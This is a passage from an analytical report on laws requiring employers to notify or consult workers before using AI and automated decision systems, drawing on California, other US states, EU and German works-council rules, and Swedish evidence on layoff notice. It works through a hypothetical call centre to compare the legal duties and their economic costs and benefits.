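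State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the earlier bill, introduced SB 947 in 2026. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) noted that the new bill, as introduced, no longer required pre-use notice. Newsom signed SB 947 without that requirement on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) requires notice only for discipline and dismissal, and only after the decision is made. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must say so when it tells the employee of the decision, and must name someone the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. SB 7 would have given workers a copy of the data itself, covering 12 months.

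SB 947 also requires a human to corroborate the system's output before the employer acts on it. The reviewer may use the same data the system used, so a supervisor could confirm a poor call score by checking the measurements behind it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) criticises the law for this and doubts that such a check amounts to a human decision. The penalty is $500 per violation. Only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, so workers cannot sue under it. But once a worker has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

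Some Californians will still get notice beforehand under the state's privacy law. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must give notice before using automated technology to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to Littler, they must also do a risk assessment and respect certain rights to opt out and to see information. Significant decisions include those on employment and pay, according to JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*. Companies that already use such tools must send the notice by 1 January, and Fisher Phillips advises them not to copy it from a template. SB 947 frees employers from similar notice duties under other state laws but specifically keeps these privacy rules in force.

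An employer can avoid giving the notice by involving a person in the decision. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that person must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to change the decision. This requires more than a signature, but the employer judges whether it has met the test, and workers who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that they should have received one.

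Illinois requires notice through its civil rights law. HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in a way that discriminates in employment, or from using it in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal without telling workers. It covers even very small employers. The statute leaves the timing and content of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. Workers can complain to the department and later take the employer to court, which they cannot do under SB 947.

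Colorado's current AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires notice when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone, including a decision about employment. If the decision goes against them, they are entitled to an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct wrong data and a human review. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and workers cannot sue under it. In May 2026 it replaced a much broader 2024 law, which had been delayed and never took effect. The 2024 law would also have required employers to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems for discrimination.

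### The duties compared

| Law | Who gets the information | How early | How much | If the employer goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Labour Code | Works council | Before the decision, with one or two months to reply | The project and its effects on work | A judge can suspend the project |
| Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 | Works council | Before the system starts | Enough to negotiate terms | A court can forbid its use |
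| European works councils, from 2029 | European works council | Before management decides | Enough to assess the effects across borders | Financial penalties |
| Canada Labour Code | Union | 120 days before | The change, its date, and the number and type of workers affected | The Board can stop it for up to 120 days |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers and their representatives | By the first working day and before changes | Data, main factors and grounds for sanctions | Penalties set by each country |
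| AI Act, Article 26(7), from December 2027 | Workers and their representatives | Before first use | That they will be subject to the system | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| GDPR | Each person | When the employer collects the data | Purposes, and the logic if fully automated | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| California, SB 947 | Workers disciplined or dismissed | After the decision | That software was the main basis | $500 per violation |
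| California privacy rules | Workers subject to the tool | Before first use | Purpose, how it works and workers' rights | Fines for each violation |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employees | Not fixed in the statute | That the employer uses AI | Complaint, then a lawsuit |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The person concerned | When the technology is used | That it is in use, with reasons if the decision is adverse | Action by the attorney general |

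Only the French, German and Canadian rules let someone stop the system. For a company with a contract and a launch date, a two-month suspension costs more than most fines and takes effect immediately. The AI Act and the GDPR allow far larger fines, but a regulator has to investigate first, and the amounts in the table are maximums. SB 947's penalty is small. If the call centre disciplined 20 agents based on their scores and sent none of them a notice, it might owe $10,000.

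Of these laws, those that cover the most people tend to require the least of employers. The GDPR applies to every employer in the EU but gives workers no say in the decision to buy a system, while the veto in German law helps only workers who have a works council.

### The call centre in three places

Suppose that the managers draw up their plan in January 2027 and that the agents in France and Germany have elected works councils.

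In France, the company would have to consult the committee on both functions of the software before deciding to buy it. If the managers hand over the documents on 15 January and the committee appoints an expert, the consultation ends by 15 March, two weeks before the pilot. The expert can test how the software scores accents or long calls, and the committee can ask about the assumptions behind the 80 job cuts in the budget. The company may go ahead even if the committee gives a negative opinion. The committee's greatest leverage is over timing, because managers who wait until March to consult would have to postpone the pilot or risk a court order.

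The company could not lawfully start the scoring pilot, even with one agent, until the German works council agreed or the conciliation board ruled. The council would probably ask for a written agreement on who sees the scores, how long the company keeps them, how agents can challenge them and whether they affect bonuses. Its position on bonuses is stronger because performance-related pay is itself subject to co-determination. If talks fail and the board needs several months, the April pilot could slip into the autumn.

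The works council cannot veto the software that answers calls. But because dismissing 80 of 200 employees is a large enough cut, the employer must hold talks on whether and how to make it, and on a social plan, a compensation package that the conciliation board can impose. The works council can also use its power over the scoring to get concessions on jobs. It might accept the system quickly in return for a promise of retraining or of no dismissals before 2029. Such a deal depends on how much the managers need the scoring by September, because a firm that mainly wants the automated answering could leave the scoring out.

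The Californian agents have no works council. If they have a union, federal labour law lets it demand bargaining over monitoring that could lead to discipline. Without a union, the company does not have to consult anybody. California's privacy law mostly covers businesses with annual revenue above about $27 million. A covered company must send the 20 agents a pre-use notice before the April pilot if the software sets bonuses by itself, but not if supervisors review each case and can overrule the score. Even then, the general part of the law would require it to tell them that it collects recordings of their voices and why.

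From July 2027, SB 947 would require the company to give an agent notice with the decision if it disciplines or dismisses them mainly because of the scores. An agent who only loses a bonus would probably get no notice, because SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. SB 7 would have required the company to tell all 20 pilot agents by the start of March about the scoring, the data behind it and any quota.

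California's AB 1883, which Newsom signed alongside SB 947, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, a feature of many call-centre systems. According to SmarterArticles, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has an exception for tools that ensure safety. A call-centre company could use software to check whether an agent read out the refund policy, but not whether the agent sounded irritated.

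### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a law that could give workers across the EU some of the rights that now apply only to platform work. President Ursula von der Leyen announced the Quality Jobs Act in September 2025. The Commission then consulted employers' organisations and unions in two rounds, as EU law requires for social policy. The first round ran over the winter of 2025 and drew responses from 12 union bodies and 22 employers' bodies, according to *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The second round closed on 28 September 2026. Its five subjects are algorithmic management, safety at work, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

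Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December 2026. The Commission had not published it by the start of that month. In a resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament had already asked the Commission for a law on the subject and made recommendations for it.

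The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents unions at EU level, has wanted a directive on algorithmic systems at work since 2022. It argues that the AI Act mainly regulates products and the GDPR protects individuals, so neither gives workers a collective say before a system is introduced. It wants employers to inform and consult unions and works councils before introducing such systems, pay for outside experts and keep a human in control of decisions. Its response to the Commission's first consultation, ETUC (2026), also calls for binding legislation on several of the consultation's other subjects, including subcontracting and safety at work.

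BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, opposes new legislation on algorithmic management. It argues that the GDPR, the AI Act, the health and safety rules and the 2002 directive already cover the risks, and that the EU should see how the AI Act works before adding to it. It also says that more duties would burden companies, especially small ones, when the EU has promised to simplify its rules and Europe already lags in adopting AI. It prefers agreements between employers and unions, such as the framework agreement on digitalisation it signed with the ETUC in 2020. That agreement includes the principle of human control, but national employers and unions have to put it into practice, and workers cannot enforce it directly in court.

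BusinessEurope is right that several laws already cover the call centre. But in a country without a rule like the French or German one, those laws would let it install the scoring after short notice and some talks, and the penalty for failing to consult might be small. Better enforcement would help where an employer ignored an existing works council, but it would not create a right to see the scoring criteria. The 2002 directive does not mention such a right, and the GDPR guarantees it only for fully automated decisions.

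Some proposals would fill this gap without a veto. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) sets out eight policy options, including disclosure to the whole workforce, an annual impact assessment, and access to data for representative bodies within their existing rights to information and consultation. Such access would give the works council the call scores themselves, so it could check whether agents with foreign accents fail more often. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess the risks before introducing a system and throughout its use, and to suspend it if it proves harmful. They would also hold employers responsible for software bought from a vendor, so the call centre could not answer a complaint by saying that the supplier keeps the criteria secret.

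Even if the Commission publishes a proposal in December 2026, the Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text, which usually takes a year or more. Countries would then normally have about two years to write it into their laws. The call centre would have finished its rollout, and probably its layoff, before the new rules applied.

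## Economic theory of mandatory notice and consultation

The laws described so far require employers to do what they could do voluntarily. The call centre could tell its agents in January that it has budgeted for 80 fewer jobs. If the warning were worth more to the agents than it cost the company, the two sides could in principle agree a deal, but such deals were rare before the law required notice. Ehrenberg and Jakubson report in *Why WARN?* on a survey of long-serving American workers who lost their jobs between 1983 and 1987, before the WARN Act took effect. Only 20% had received written notice, and only 7% had received it two months or more ahead.

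One explanation for why employers do not give notice voluntarily is that it hurts them and benefits others. Workers who know they are losing their jobs can look for new ones while still being paid, and both they and their next employer benefit if they find a better job. Meanwhile, they spend time on applications and have less reason to please their current employer. The employer therefore does not give notice even when workers would gain more than it would lose.

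### When notice pays and when severance does

*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a two-period model. A worker produces *y* in each period, for a wage that the two sides fix at the start. Competition between employers drives profits to zero, so the wage equals *y* if no law requires notice. Everyone knows that, with probability *θ*, the worker's output will fall by a share *z* in the second period, but only the employer learns, at the start of the first period, whether the fall is coming. If it is, the worker would produce more elsewhere, and the employer will lay them off between the two periods and has to decide only whether to tell them in advance.

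Giving notice costs the employer *αy*, where *α* is the share of first-period output *y* lost because the worker is job-hunting and making less effort. The worker gains *σ*, the difference between what they can expect with notice and without it. Part of this gain comes from an extra round of job search, and the rest comes from searching while employed, which may work better than searching while unemployed. Notice raises total output if *σ* is larger than *αy*, but the employer never gives it without a law.

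A legal duty to give notice leaves the employer with three options, and it picks the cheapest:

- It can give notice, which costs *αy*.
- It can say nothing and pay severance of *σ*, which exactly makes up for the missing notice.
- It can postpone the layoff and keep the worker through the second period. This costs (1 − *θ*/2)*zy*, which is the lost output, reduced somewhat because workers accept lower wages from an employer that does not lay people off.

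In an invented example, each period lasts two months and a call-centre agent produces $8,000 in that time. There is a one-in-five chance that software will cut the value of the agent's work by three quarters. An agent laid off without warning has a 50% chance of finding a job for the second period that pays $7,000, and otherwise spends it at home, which is worth $2,000 to them, so they can expect $4,500 on average. An agent with notice has a 60% chance of finding a job at $7,500 before leaving. If that fails, they search again and can expect the same $4,500 as an agent without notice. Their average is therefore $6,300, and *σ*, the difference between the two averages, is $1,800.

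Two hypothetical agents have the same job prospects. One answers routine enquiries and would produce 15% less after getting notice. The other sells service upgrades, which depends heavily on effort, and would produce 40% less.

| | Enquiries agent | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving notice, *αy* | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| Cost of severance, *σ* | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Cost of postponing the layoff | $5,400 | $5,400 |
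| What the company does | Gives notice | Pays severance |
| Change in total output compared with silence | Up $600 | None |

The company gives the enquiries agent notice, which it would not have done without the law. For the sales agent, notice would destroy $3,200 of output to give the agent $1,800, so the company pays the $1,800 instead. The agent is as well off as with notice, and the company saves $1,400. A law that banned such payments would force the company to give notice and lose that $1,400. In this model, the payment lets employers avoid the rule but also partly corrects the rule's flaws, because employers use it where notice would do more harm than good.

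In this model, workers pay for the mandate through lower wages. Since the company expects to bear these costs one time in five, it offers the enquiries agent about $133 less per period. The agent is still $120 better off on average. The sales agent's wage falls by $200 per period, which the agent recovers on average through severance.

### Limits of paying instead

The payment works this well only if the two sides agree on the right amount. Under the WARN Act, the company would owe two months' wages, or about $8,000, for giving no notice, so it would rather give the sales agent notice and lose $3,200. Both sides would be better off if the company instead paid the agent between $1,800 and $3,200 to give up the notice, and Cederlöf and colleagues note that such agreements are legal in both Sweden and the United States. In Sweden a union typically negotiates them, but an American agent without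 a union would have to work out alone what two months' notice was worth and could easily accept too little.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff* (2021), Cederlöf and colleagues show that a company short of cash will give notice even when notice is wasteful, because it can't afford the severance. This matters less for a profitable company replacing staff with software than for a failing one.

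Severance also compensates only the worker. Ehrenberg and Jakubson point out that an employer does not bear the full cost of a mass layoff, because its unemployment insurance taxes rise by less than the benefits its former workers draw, and it does not pay for the extra social services the town has to provide. If the call centre pays all 80 agents to leave at once, the agents may be no worse off, but the agencies that might have retrained them lose the two months they would have had to prepare.

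### Why workers don't buy notice themselves

If notice is worth $1,800 to the enquiries agent and costs the company $1,200, the agent could ask for it when taking the job and accept slightly lower pay. The 2021 paper shows that if workers and employers could write such contracts freely, they would already include notice wherever it was efficient, and a law would change only the terms. The case for a mandate therefore depends on some obstacle to these contracts. Cederlöf and colleagues suggest that workers overestimate how secure their jobs are, so they will not accept lower pay for a warning they don't expect to need. The two sides also can't easily make the deal later, because a company's offer to sell an agent news about their job would reveal the news.

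Kuhn (1992), in *Mandatory Notice*, reaches a more mixed conclusion from a model in which a firm learns whether it will survive and its workers do not. In one version, firms set wages after learning their prospects. Firms that will stay open then pay more to prove it, so workers can infer from their pay which firms will close. A notice law gives these workers no new information, and if it has any effect, it hurts them, because stable firms can stop paying extra. In the other version, firms must set wages before learning their prospects. Stable and failing firms then look the same to workers, and a notice law can make both workers and firms better off.

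Cederlöf and colleagues describe the mandate in Kuhn's model as a commitment device. An employer might recruit more easily by promising to warn its staff of layoffs, but applicants know it would gain by breaking the promise once it had bad news. The law makes the promise believable. The call centre is probably closer to the version in which a law helps, because companies tend to review pay at fixed intervals, whereas managers can decide to replace people with software at any time of year.

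### Why firms resist works councils

Notice helps workers respond to an employer's decision, while consultation may change it. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, ask why most Western European countries require works councils by law if, as many managers told interviewers, councils are good for the firm. They answer that a council changes both the total gain from running the firm and how the firm and its workers divide it. As the council gets more power, the total first rises because decisions improve, then falls because managers lose too much control, while the workers' share rises throughout.

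The following invented figures show what happens.

| Council's power | Total gain | Workers' share | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Weak | 106 | 23% | 24.4 | 81.6 |
| Moderate | 110 | 30% | 33 | 77 |
| Strong | 104 | 45% | 46.8 | 57.2 |

The moderate council produces the most, but the firm would prefer a weak council and the workers a strong one. If elections and meetings cost 3, the firm's return from a weak council drops to 79.3, which is less than it earns with no council, so it won't set one up. A moderate council would still have added 7 to the total. Freeman and Lazear conclude that the law has to create councils, with powers somewhere between what each side wants. They admit that lawmakers don't know what level of power is best.

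History gives them some support. In the 1920s many American firms voluntarily set up councils, which at their peak covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most firms abandoned them within the following decade, and many cut wages and jobs without consulting anyone when business got worse. Voluntary consultation on AI could fail in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that workers without representation depend on managers' commitment and have little recourse if priorities change.

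### How a council could raise the total

In Freeman and Lazear's first mechanism, consultation makes bad news credible. Suppose managers ask agents to work faster because the site is in trouble. The agents rate a normal pace at 10, a fast pace at 6 and losing their jobs at 2. In good times the site survives at either pace, but in bad times it closes unless they speed up. If they believe that times are good 80% of the time, they expect an average of 8.4 from refusing and 6 from agreeing. They refuse, and the site closes in the other 20% of cases. Agents who knew the truth would work fast only in bad times and average 9.2. The firm would also be better off because the site would survive.

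Managers can't convince workers that the firm is in trouble just by being honest, because workers know that managers would like them to work faster in good times too. A works council that sees the accounts can confirm that the trouble is real. One manager who dealt with councils told interviewers, "They are more credible than management." A firm could open its books voluntarily, but if it did so only in bad years, workers would realise that all the other years were good. Firms therefore disclose less than would be best for everyone, which is Freeman and Lazear's argument for mandatory disclosure.

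Workers also need to share information with the firm. They may hide what they know if the firm could use it against them, for instance to cut piece rates or speed up an assembly line. They will speak more freely if they have some say in how the firm uses the information. Call-centre agents who explain which calls the software gets wrong are helping to improve their own replacement, so they may say little unless their employer promises something in return, such as retraining.

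Freeman and Lazear compare the decision to consult with the choice facing an American football team that has 30 seconds left to score. The players can stop to agree a plan, which leaves time for only one attempt, or keep playing and have two. If a planned attempt has a 50% chance of success and each unplanned attempt has a 29% chance, stopping is slightly better, because the chance of scoring in two unplanned attempts is 49.6%. Consultation is worthwhile if each side knows something useful that the other doesn't, or if the discussion produces a new idea, provided the delay doesn't use up too many attempts. A call centre easily meets the first condition, since managers know the budget and the contract, and agents know the callers.

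### Objections to mandates

Employers worry most that workers given notice will slow down or leave early. The model of notice counts the slowdown as part of the cost, and an employer can pay severance instead if that cost is too high. Staying silent can also cost an employer money. Weingarden (2016) models a firm that avoids small staff cuts so that its workers won't guess that business is bad and stop trying. It keeps people it does not need until conditions pass a certain point, then lays off many at once. The model of notice leaves out early departures, because its workers all stay until the layoff. The severance option does less for the call centre if its most experienced agents resign in May and the software is not ready until September. Severance compensates agents for the warning they missed, but it doesn't keep anyone at work, so the company would need to offer a bonus for staying.

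Another objection is that mandatory notice delays layoffs. In *Online Appendix for "Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search and Efficiency"* (2024), Cederlöf and colleagues work out how an employer that has to give notice will time it when the worker's output is falling steadily. The employer gives notice before the worker's output falls below their wage, but keeps the worker for some time after that point. The share of the notice period that comes after that point equals *α*. With 60 days' notice, the enquiries agent is told 51 days before that point and leaves 9 days after it. If the company could not pay the sales agent to leave, that agent would be told 36 days before and leave 24 days after. With the 90 days in the first version of California's SB 951, the delays would grow to 13.5 and 36 days.

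This is an argument against very long notice periods, but not against short ones. Cederlöf and colleagues find that lengthening the period helps workers who already get notice, makes little difference where employers switch from notice to severance, and reduces output where employers postpone layoffs. The best length is where the gain to workers who already get notice equals the output lost to postponed layoffs. They conclude that some mandatory notice is generally worthwhile, but they are less sure how much. Their Swedish estimate of the net gain is positive but too imprecise to rule out a loss.

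Opponents also expect employers who face higher layoff costs to hire fewer people. Ehrenberg and Jakubson list this among the arguments against the WARN Act, along with the prediction that firms would use overtime instead of new staff. In the worked example above, hiring holds up only because wages fall to cover the cost. Where a minimum wage or a collective agreement prevents that, hiring may fall instead, an effect Cederlöf and colleagues do not measure. *Time to Say Goodbye* (Ifergane, 2022) finds, in a model based on the Israeli labour market, that notice discourages firms from creating jobs. But notice is also a form of insurance, and Ifergane (2025) argues that, unlike unemployment benefits, it can encourage unemployed people to search harder. A country might therefore want some notice even if it means fewer jobs.

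Early disclosure can leak a company's plans. Ehrenberg and Jakubson report the fear that customers will stop ordering, banks will refuse credit and buyers for the plant will disappear. The WARN Act partly addresses this with an exception for companies seeking money to stay open. A works council can also receive plans in confidence, and Freeman and Lazear add that a leak that helps a rival may hurt the firm without harming society. However, a council bound to secrecy can negotiate over the 80 job cuts but can't tell the agents to start looking for work.

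The last objection is that workers' representatives will use a right to be consulted to extract other concessions. Freeman and Lazear agree that this happens. Managers in Germany told interviewers that councils had traded their legal say over holiday dates or layoff terms for pay above the industry agreement. Freeman and Lazear also worry that people who dislike their jobs or hold minority views are the most likely to stand for election. They suggest limiting members' paid time for council work or choosing members at random, like a jury. They think councils work best where unions and employers settle most pay at industry level and the law forbids councils to strike, because there is then less to extract. That answer doesn't carry over easily to the United States, where companies mostly set pay themselves. It also doesn't remove the problem in Germany, where a council that can hold up the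 call-scoring software for months has something valuable to trade.

### How well the models fit AI

None of these models was built for a company buying AI. The rest of this argument applies them to that case, which goes beyond the original papers.

In the model of notice, the employer knows that the worker's output will fall, but the call centre's managers are still guessing in January. Some employers may know very little. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers who received information about automation became more likely to plan further training for their staff, which suggests that the information was new to them. If managers don't know who will be affected, they have to warn everyone. Suppose they tell all 200 agents that 80 jobs may go, and each agent then works 15% less for two months, like the enquiries agent. The company loses $240,000 of output. The 80 who leave gain $144,000, and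 the other 120 have worried needlessly. Warning only the right 80 people would have cost $96,000 in lost output.

On these figures, a general warning is worthwhile only if it reduces output by less than 9% per agent, or less than 4.5% if there is a 50% chance that the software will fail and nobody will have to leave. The loss could be that small, since a vague warning should distract people less than a layoff letter. The benefits may also be larger than the model estimates, because it includes only job search. Agents whose whole occupation is shrinking may need to train for a different one, and two months is rarely enough for that.

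Workers may also know more than the model assumes. Ehrenberg and Jakubson observe that written notice matters only if it gives people new information. Call-center agents who see a chatbot taking more of their calls each month may start looking for work without written notice. The gain from notice would then be small, although the agents would still not know how many jobs the company plans to cut.

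The payment option does not work when the company cuts jobs by not replacing people who leave, because it cannot compensate applicants it never hired. A public notice, such as the hiring report that California's legislature removed from SB 951, would help students, job seekers and training providers, who could not bargain with the company for it.

Notice benefits agents who keep their jobs by letting them question the scores, prepare for harder calls or influence which tasks the software takes, rather than by giving them time to find new work. For these agents, the case for consultation is stronger than the case for notice, because workers know things about their own preferences that managers don't. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) shows that this kind of private information can reverse predictions about how automation affects the labour market. The paper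 does not discuss works councils, but a council is one way for managers to learn which tasks agents would happily give up, such as billing queries, and which they would hate to lose, such as calls where they can help someone.

Freeman and Lazear's argument about credibility fits AI less well. A council can check accounts because they record what has already happened, but a business case for software is a forecast. The council can confirm that the budget contains 80 fewer jobs, but neither it nor the managers can confirm that the software will handle enough calls to make the cuts possible. One response is to consult more than once. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* recommends informing representatives before a system arrives, letting them test it during the rollout, and afterwards checking its errors, its effects on workload and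 whether promised redeployments took place. The later talks would have better information, such as how many calls the software had answered, but by then the company would have signed the contract.

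## Natural experiments on notice of layoff

In the model of notice, a law is worth having if workers gain more from an early start on job-hunting than their employer loses in output. Both amounts are hard to measure because employers decide whom to warn and how early, so people who get long notice differ from people who get none. Simply comparing the two groups mixes the effect of notice with those differences. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a rule that treats otherwise similar people differently. Sweden has such a rule, which takes effect when a worker turns 55.

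### The age-55 rule in Sweden

Swedish law requires one to six months' written notice, depending on length of service. Many collective agreements for white-collar staff in private companies add another six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. If a company dismisses two colleagues with equal service on the same day, a 54-year-old may get six months' notice and a 56-year-old twelve. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test their model in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*.

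The study links official records of layoffs of five or more people from 2005 to 2016, including the dates on which each person received notice and was due to leave, to records of pay, jobs and benefits. Its main comparison covers 10,275 white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 and uses regression discontinuity, a method that fits a trend line by age on each side of 55 and measures the gap between the lines at that age. Gradual effects of getting older appear in the slopes of the lines, so the gap should reflect only the rule.

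The method would fail if another rule also changed at age 55, or if employers hurried to send notices before workers turned 55. Cederlöf and colleagues have to assume that no other rule changed at that age. They checked for hurried notices and found no pile-up just below 55. Workers on the two sides of the cutoff also had similar education and earlier pay.

| | Just under 55 | Just over 55 |
|---|---|---|
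| Notice received | 6.7 months | 9.3 months |
| Time still with the old employer, over two years | 7.9 months | 9.2 months |
| Time without work, over two years | 6.8 months | 5.6 months |
| Moved straight into the new job, among those who found one | 57% | 64% |
| Pay in the new job compared with the old one | 9.3% lower | 6.1% lower |
| Earnings in the calendar year after notice | 361,000 kronor | 399,000 kronor |

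Actual notice rose by 2.6 months, much less than six, because not everybody over 55 qualified and some people took money to leave early. Workers above the threshold received 17,000 kronor more in severance on average, about half a month's wage. Tax records do not list severance separately, so Cederlöf and colleagues estimated it as what the employer paid in the final year beyond normal wages. Their estimates closely matched the severance that employers reported in a survey.

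With the extra notice, workers over 55 stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent 1.2 months less out of work, so they started new jobs at about the same time as the younger group.

Over the first two calendar years, the longer notice was worth 1.6 months' pay to the average worker. Less time without work accounted for 59% of this gain, severance for 27% and higher wages in the new job for 14%.

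Two years after notice, the pay gap between the groups had closed, probably because people who had first taken worse jobs had more reason to move on. Longer notice also did not reduce the larger loss in both groups, where workers were still earning about a quarter less two years after the layoff than before it.

### Was it the notice or the money?

Workers over 55 got both longer notice and more severance, so their age alone can't show which helped. Cederlöf and colleagues used the ages of the other people in the same layoff to separate the two effects.

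Unions in Sweden negotiate for everyone in a layoff at once. If many of the people losing their jobs are over 55, the employer has more long notice periods to buy out, and the better terms tend to spread to younger colleagues. On the Swedish estimates, a 45-year-old would get about 12,000 kronor more in severance if half of their dismissed colleagues were over 55 than if a tenth were, but their notice would hardly differ. Comparing such workers shows the effect of extra severance without extra notice. The researchers subtracted that effect from the jump at age 55 to estimate the effect of notice.

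A Swedish study found that one more month of notice reduced time without work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7%. An extra 30,000 kronor of severance, roughly a month's salary, increased time without work by 1.5 months and had no effect on pay.

The severance result is the weaker of the two. Colleagues' ages predict severance only moderately well, and layoffs with many older workers may happen in industries or towns with fewer vacancies. Cederlöf and colleagues controlled for industry, firm size and the workforce's average age, and found that colleagues' ages did not predict a worker's earlier earnings, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The estimate is also much larger than that of an earlier study by Card, Chetty and Weber, who found that two months' mandatory severance pay lengthened joblessness by only ten days. One possible reason is that the Swedish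 estimate describes people who chose money over notice, who may have had the least to gain from looking for work early.

On these figures, a call centre agent would come out ahead by taking four months' wages instead of two months' notice. In Sweden, a month of notice was worth about 0.7 months' pay to the worker, counting both the higher wages and the shorter time without work, so two months would be worth about 1.4 months' pay. However, the money would not help the agent find a better job, and an American agent might lose health insurance two months sooner.

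### Why searching from a job works better

In Sweden's labour force survey, about 10% of workers who were later laid off were actively looking for another job some months before they got notice. The share rose when the employer first reported a coming layoff to the employment service, and reached about 30% when workers got their individual notices.

Cederlöf and colleagues used three methods to compare how much a given amount of searching improves the chance of finding a job for employed and unemployed people. One method followed the same people through spells of employment and unemployment, so that differences between the two groups could not explain the result. Searching while employed was 12% to 29% more effective, depending on the method. People who moved directly from the old job to a new one accounted for about 91% of the wage gain from longer notice.

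Someone who looks for work while still employed can turn down a bad offer. Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* adds that unemployed applicants face stigma and pressure to accept lower offers. Unemployment benefits ease the pressure but not the stigma, and more generous benefits usually delay a return to work. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the effect of notice on later wages is roughly ten times the effect earlier research found for longer benefits.

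### What notice costs the firm

Cederlöf and colleagues measured how much less people work once they are notified of a layoff. They compared firms that had laid off similar shares of their staff but had to give different lengths of notice because their workers differed in age and length of service. Firms could distort this comparison by choosing whom to dismiss or by paying people to leave quickly, so the researchers calculated how much notice each firm would have owed if it had dismissed its newest workers first, following Sweden's last-in, first-out rule.

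Across 3,218 layoffs, the Swedish researchers' four estimates of the fall in a notified worker's output ranged from 27% to 46% and averaged 37%. The estimates use the whole firm's revenue, so they include any effect on the colleagues who stay. They are consistent with two smaller pieces of evidence that the researchers cite. Kuhn and Yu found that the productivity of retail teams fell during notice periods, and Alfitian and Vogelsang found that absences rose sharply around the time people learned of their dismissal.

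The earlier example of the enquiries agent assumed a fall of 15%. A fall of 37% would change the result, because notice would cost the company $2,960, more than the $1,800 it would pay the agent to leave. But call scoring could make a slowdown harder to hide in a call centre than in most Swedish offices.

Notice also keeps people in jobs that are no longer worth doing. The employers in the study did not send notices earlier to make up for the longer notice period, so workers over 55 left later. To estimate the cost of this delay, Cederlöf and colleagues looked at workplaces that had two layoffs three to six months apart. The longest-serving person in the first layoff and the shortest-serving person in the second were nearly interchangeable, since a slightly larger first layoff would have included both. The person who left later lost 1.21 months' earnings compared with the one who left earlier.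 The layoffs were 4.14 months apart on average, so each month of delay cost the worker about 0.29 months' earnings.

| Effect of the age-55 rule, per laid-off worker | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Less time without work and better-paid new jobs | +1.16 |
| Lower output during the extra 1.3 months with the old employer | −0.49 |
| Delay in moving to more productive work | −0.38 |
| Net gain in production | +0.29 |

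The table leaves out severance because it only moves money from the firm to the worker. The standard error of the net gain is 0.35, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.4 months' pay to a gain of one month. The gain also depends on the estimate of lost output. It would fall to about 0.17 with the highest estimate, 46%, and rise to about 0.42 with the lowest.

Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the state gains 0.41 months' pay for each worker who gets the longer notice (standard error 0.24). More than half of that comes from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on the extra production. If every job separation in Sweden brought the same benefit, total labour income would rise by 0.25%, but they doubt that every separation would, because older workers with long service may gain more from notice than most workers do.

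### Older studies from the United States and Canada

Research from the 1980s and 1990s mostly found smaller effects. It compared workers who had received notice with workers who had not, usually in American surveys of people who had lost their jobs in the previous few years. Ruhm (1992), in *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness*, tried to correct for the fact that employers had chosen whom to warn. He concluded that notice shortened joblessness by only two to five working days, and that earlier studies had substantially overstated the effect. In Sweden, one extra month of notice shortened joblessness by about 13 working days.

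Older evidence on pay is more favourable. Ruhm's *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings* (1994) found that workers who had received as much notice as the WARN Act requires earned about 10% more three to five years after losing their jobs than workers who had received none. Ruhm was not sure that notice was the cause. The Swedish gap had disappeared after two years, which is a reason to share his doubt, although he compared notice with no notice and the Swedish researchers compared long notice with longer notice.

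Jones and Kuhn (1995), in *Mandatory Notice and Unemployment*, used records from Ontario's labour ministry. Workers with longer notice spent much less time unemployed, but most of the difference vanished when they controlled for personal characteristics and used only differences in notice between firms. Short notice could still make a substantial difference to a worker's chance of a brief spell of unemployment, but even very long notice did little to prevent long-term unemployment.

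The weaker designs can overstate or understate the benefit of notice. They overstate it if employers tend to notify workers who already have good prospects. In recent American data, notified workers had longer service and higher pay than other laid-off workers, and more of them had health insurance. But Ruhm found in 1994 that early warnings went disproportionately to people who could expect low wages in their next job, which would hide some of the benefit.

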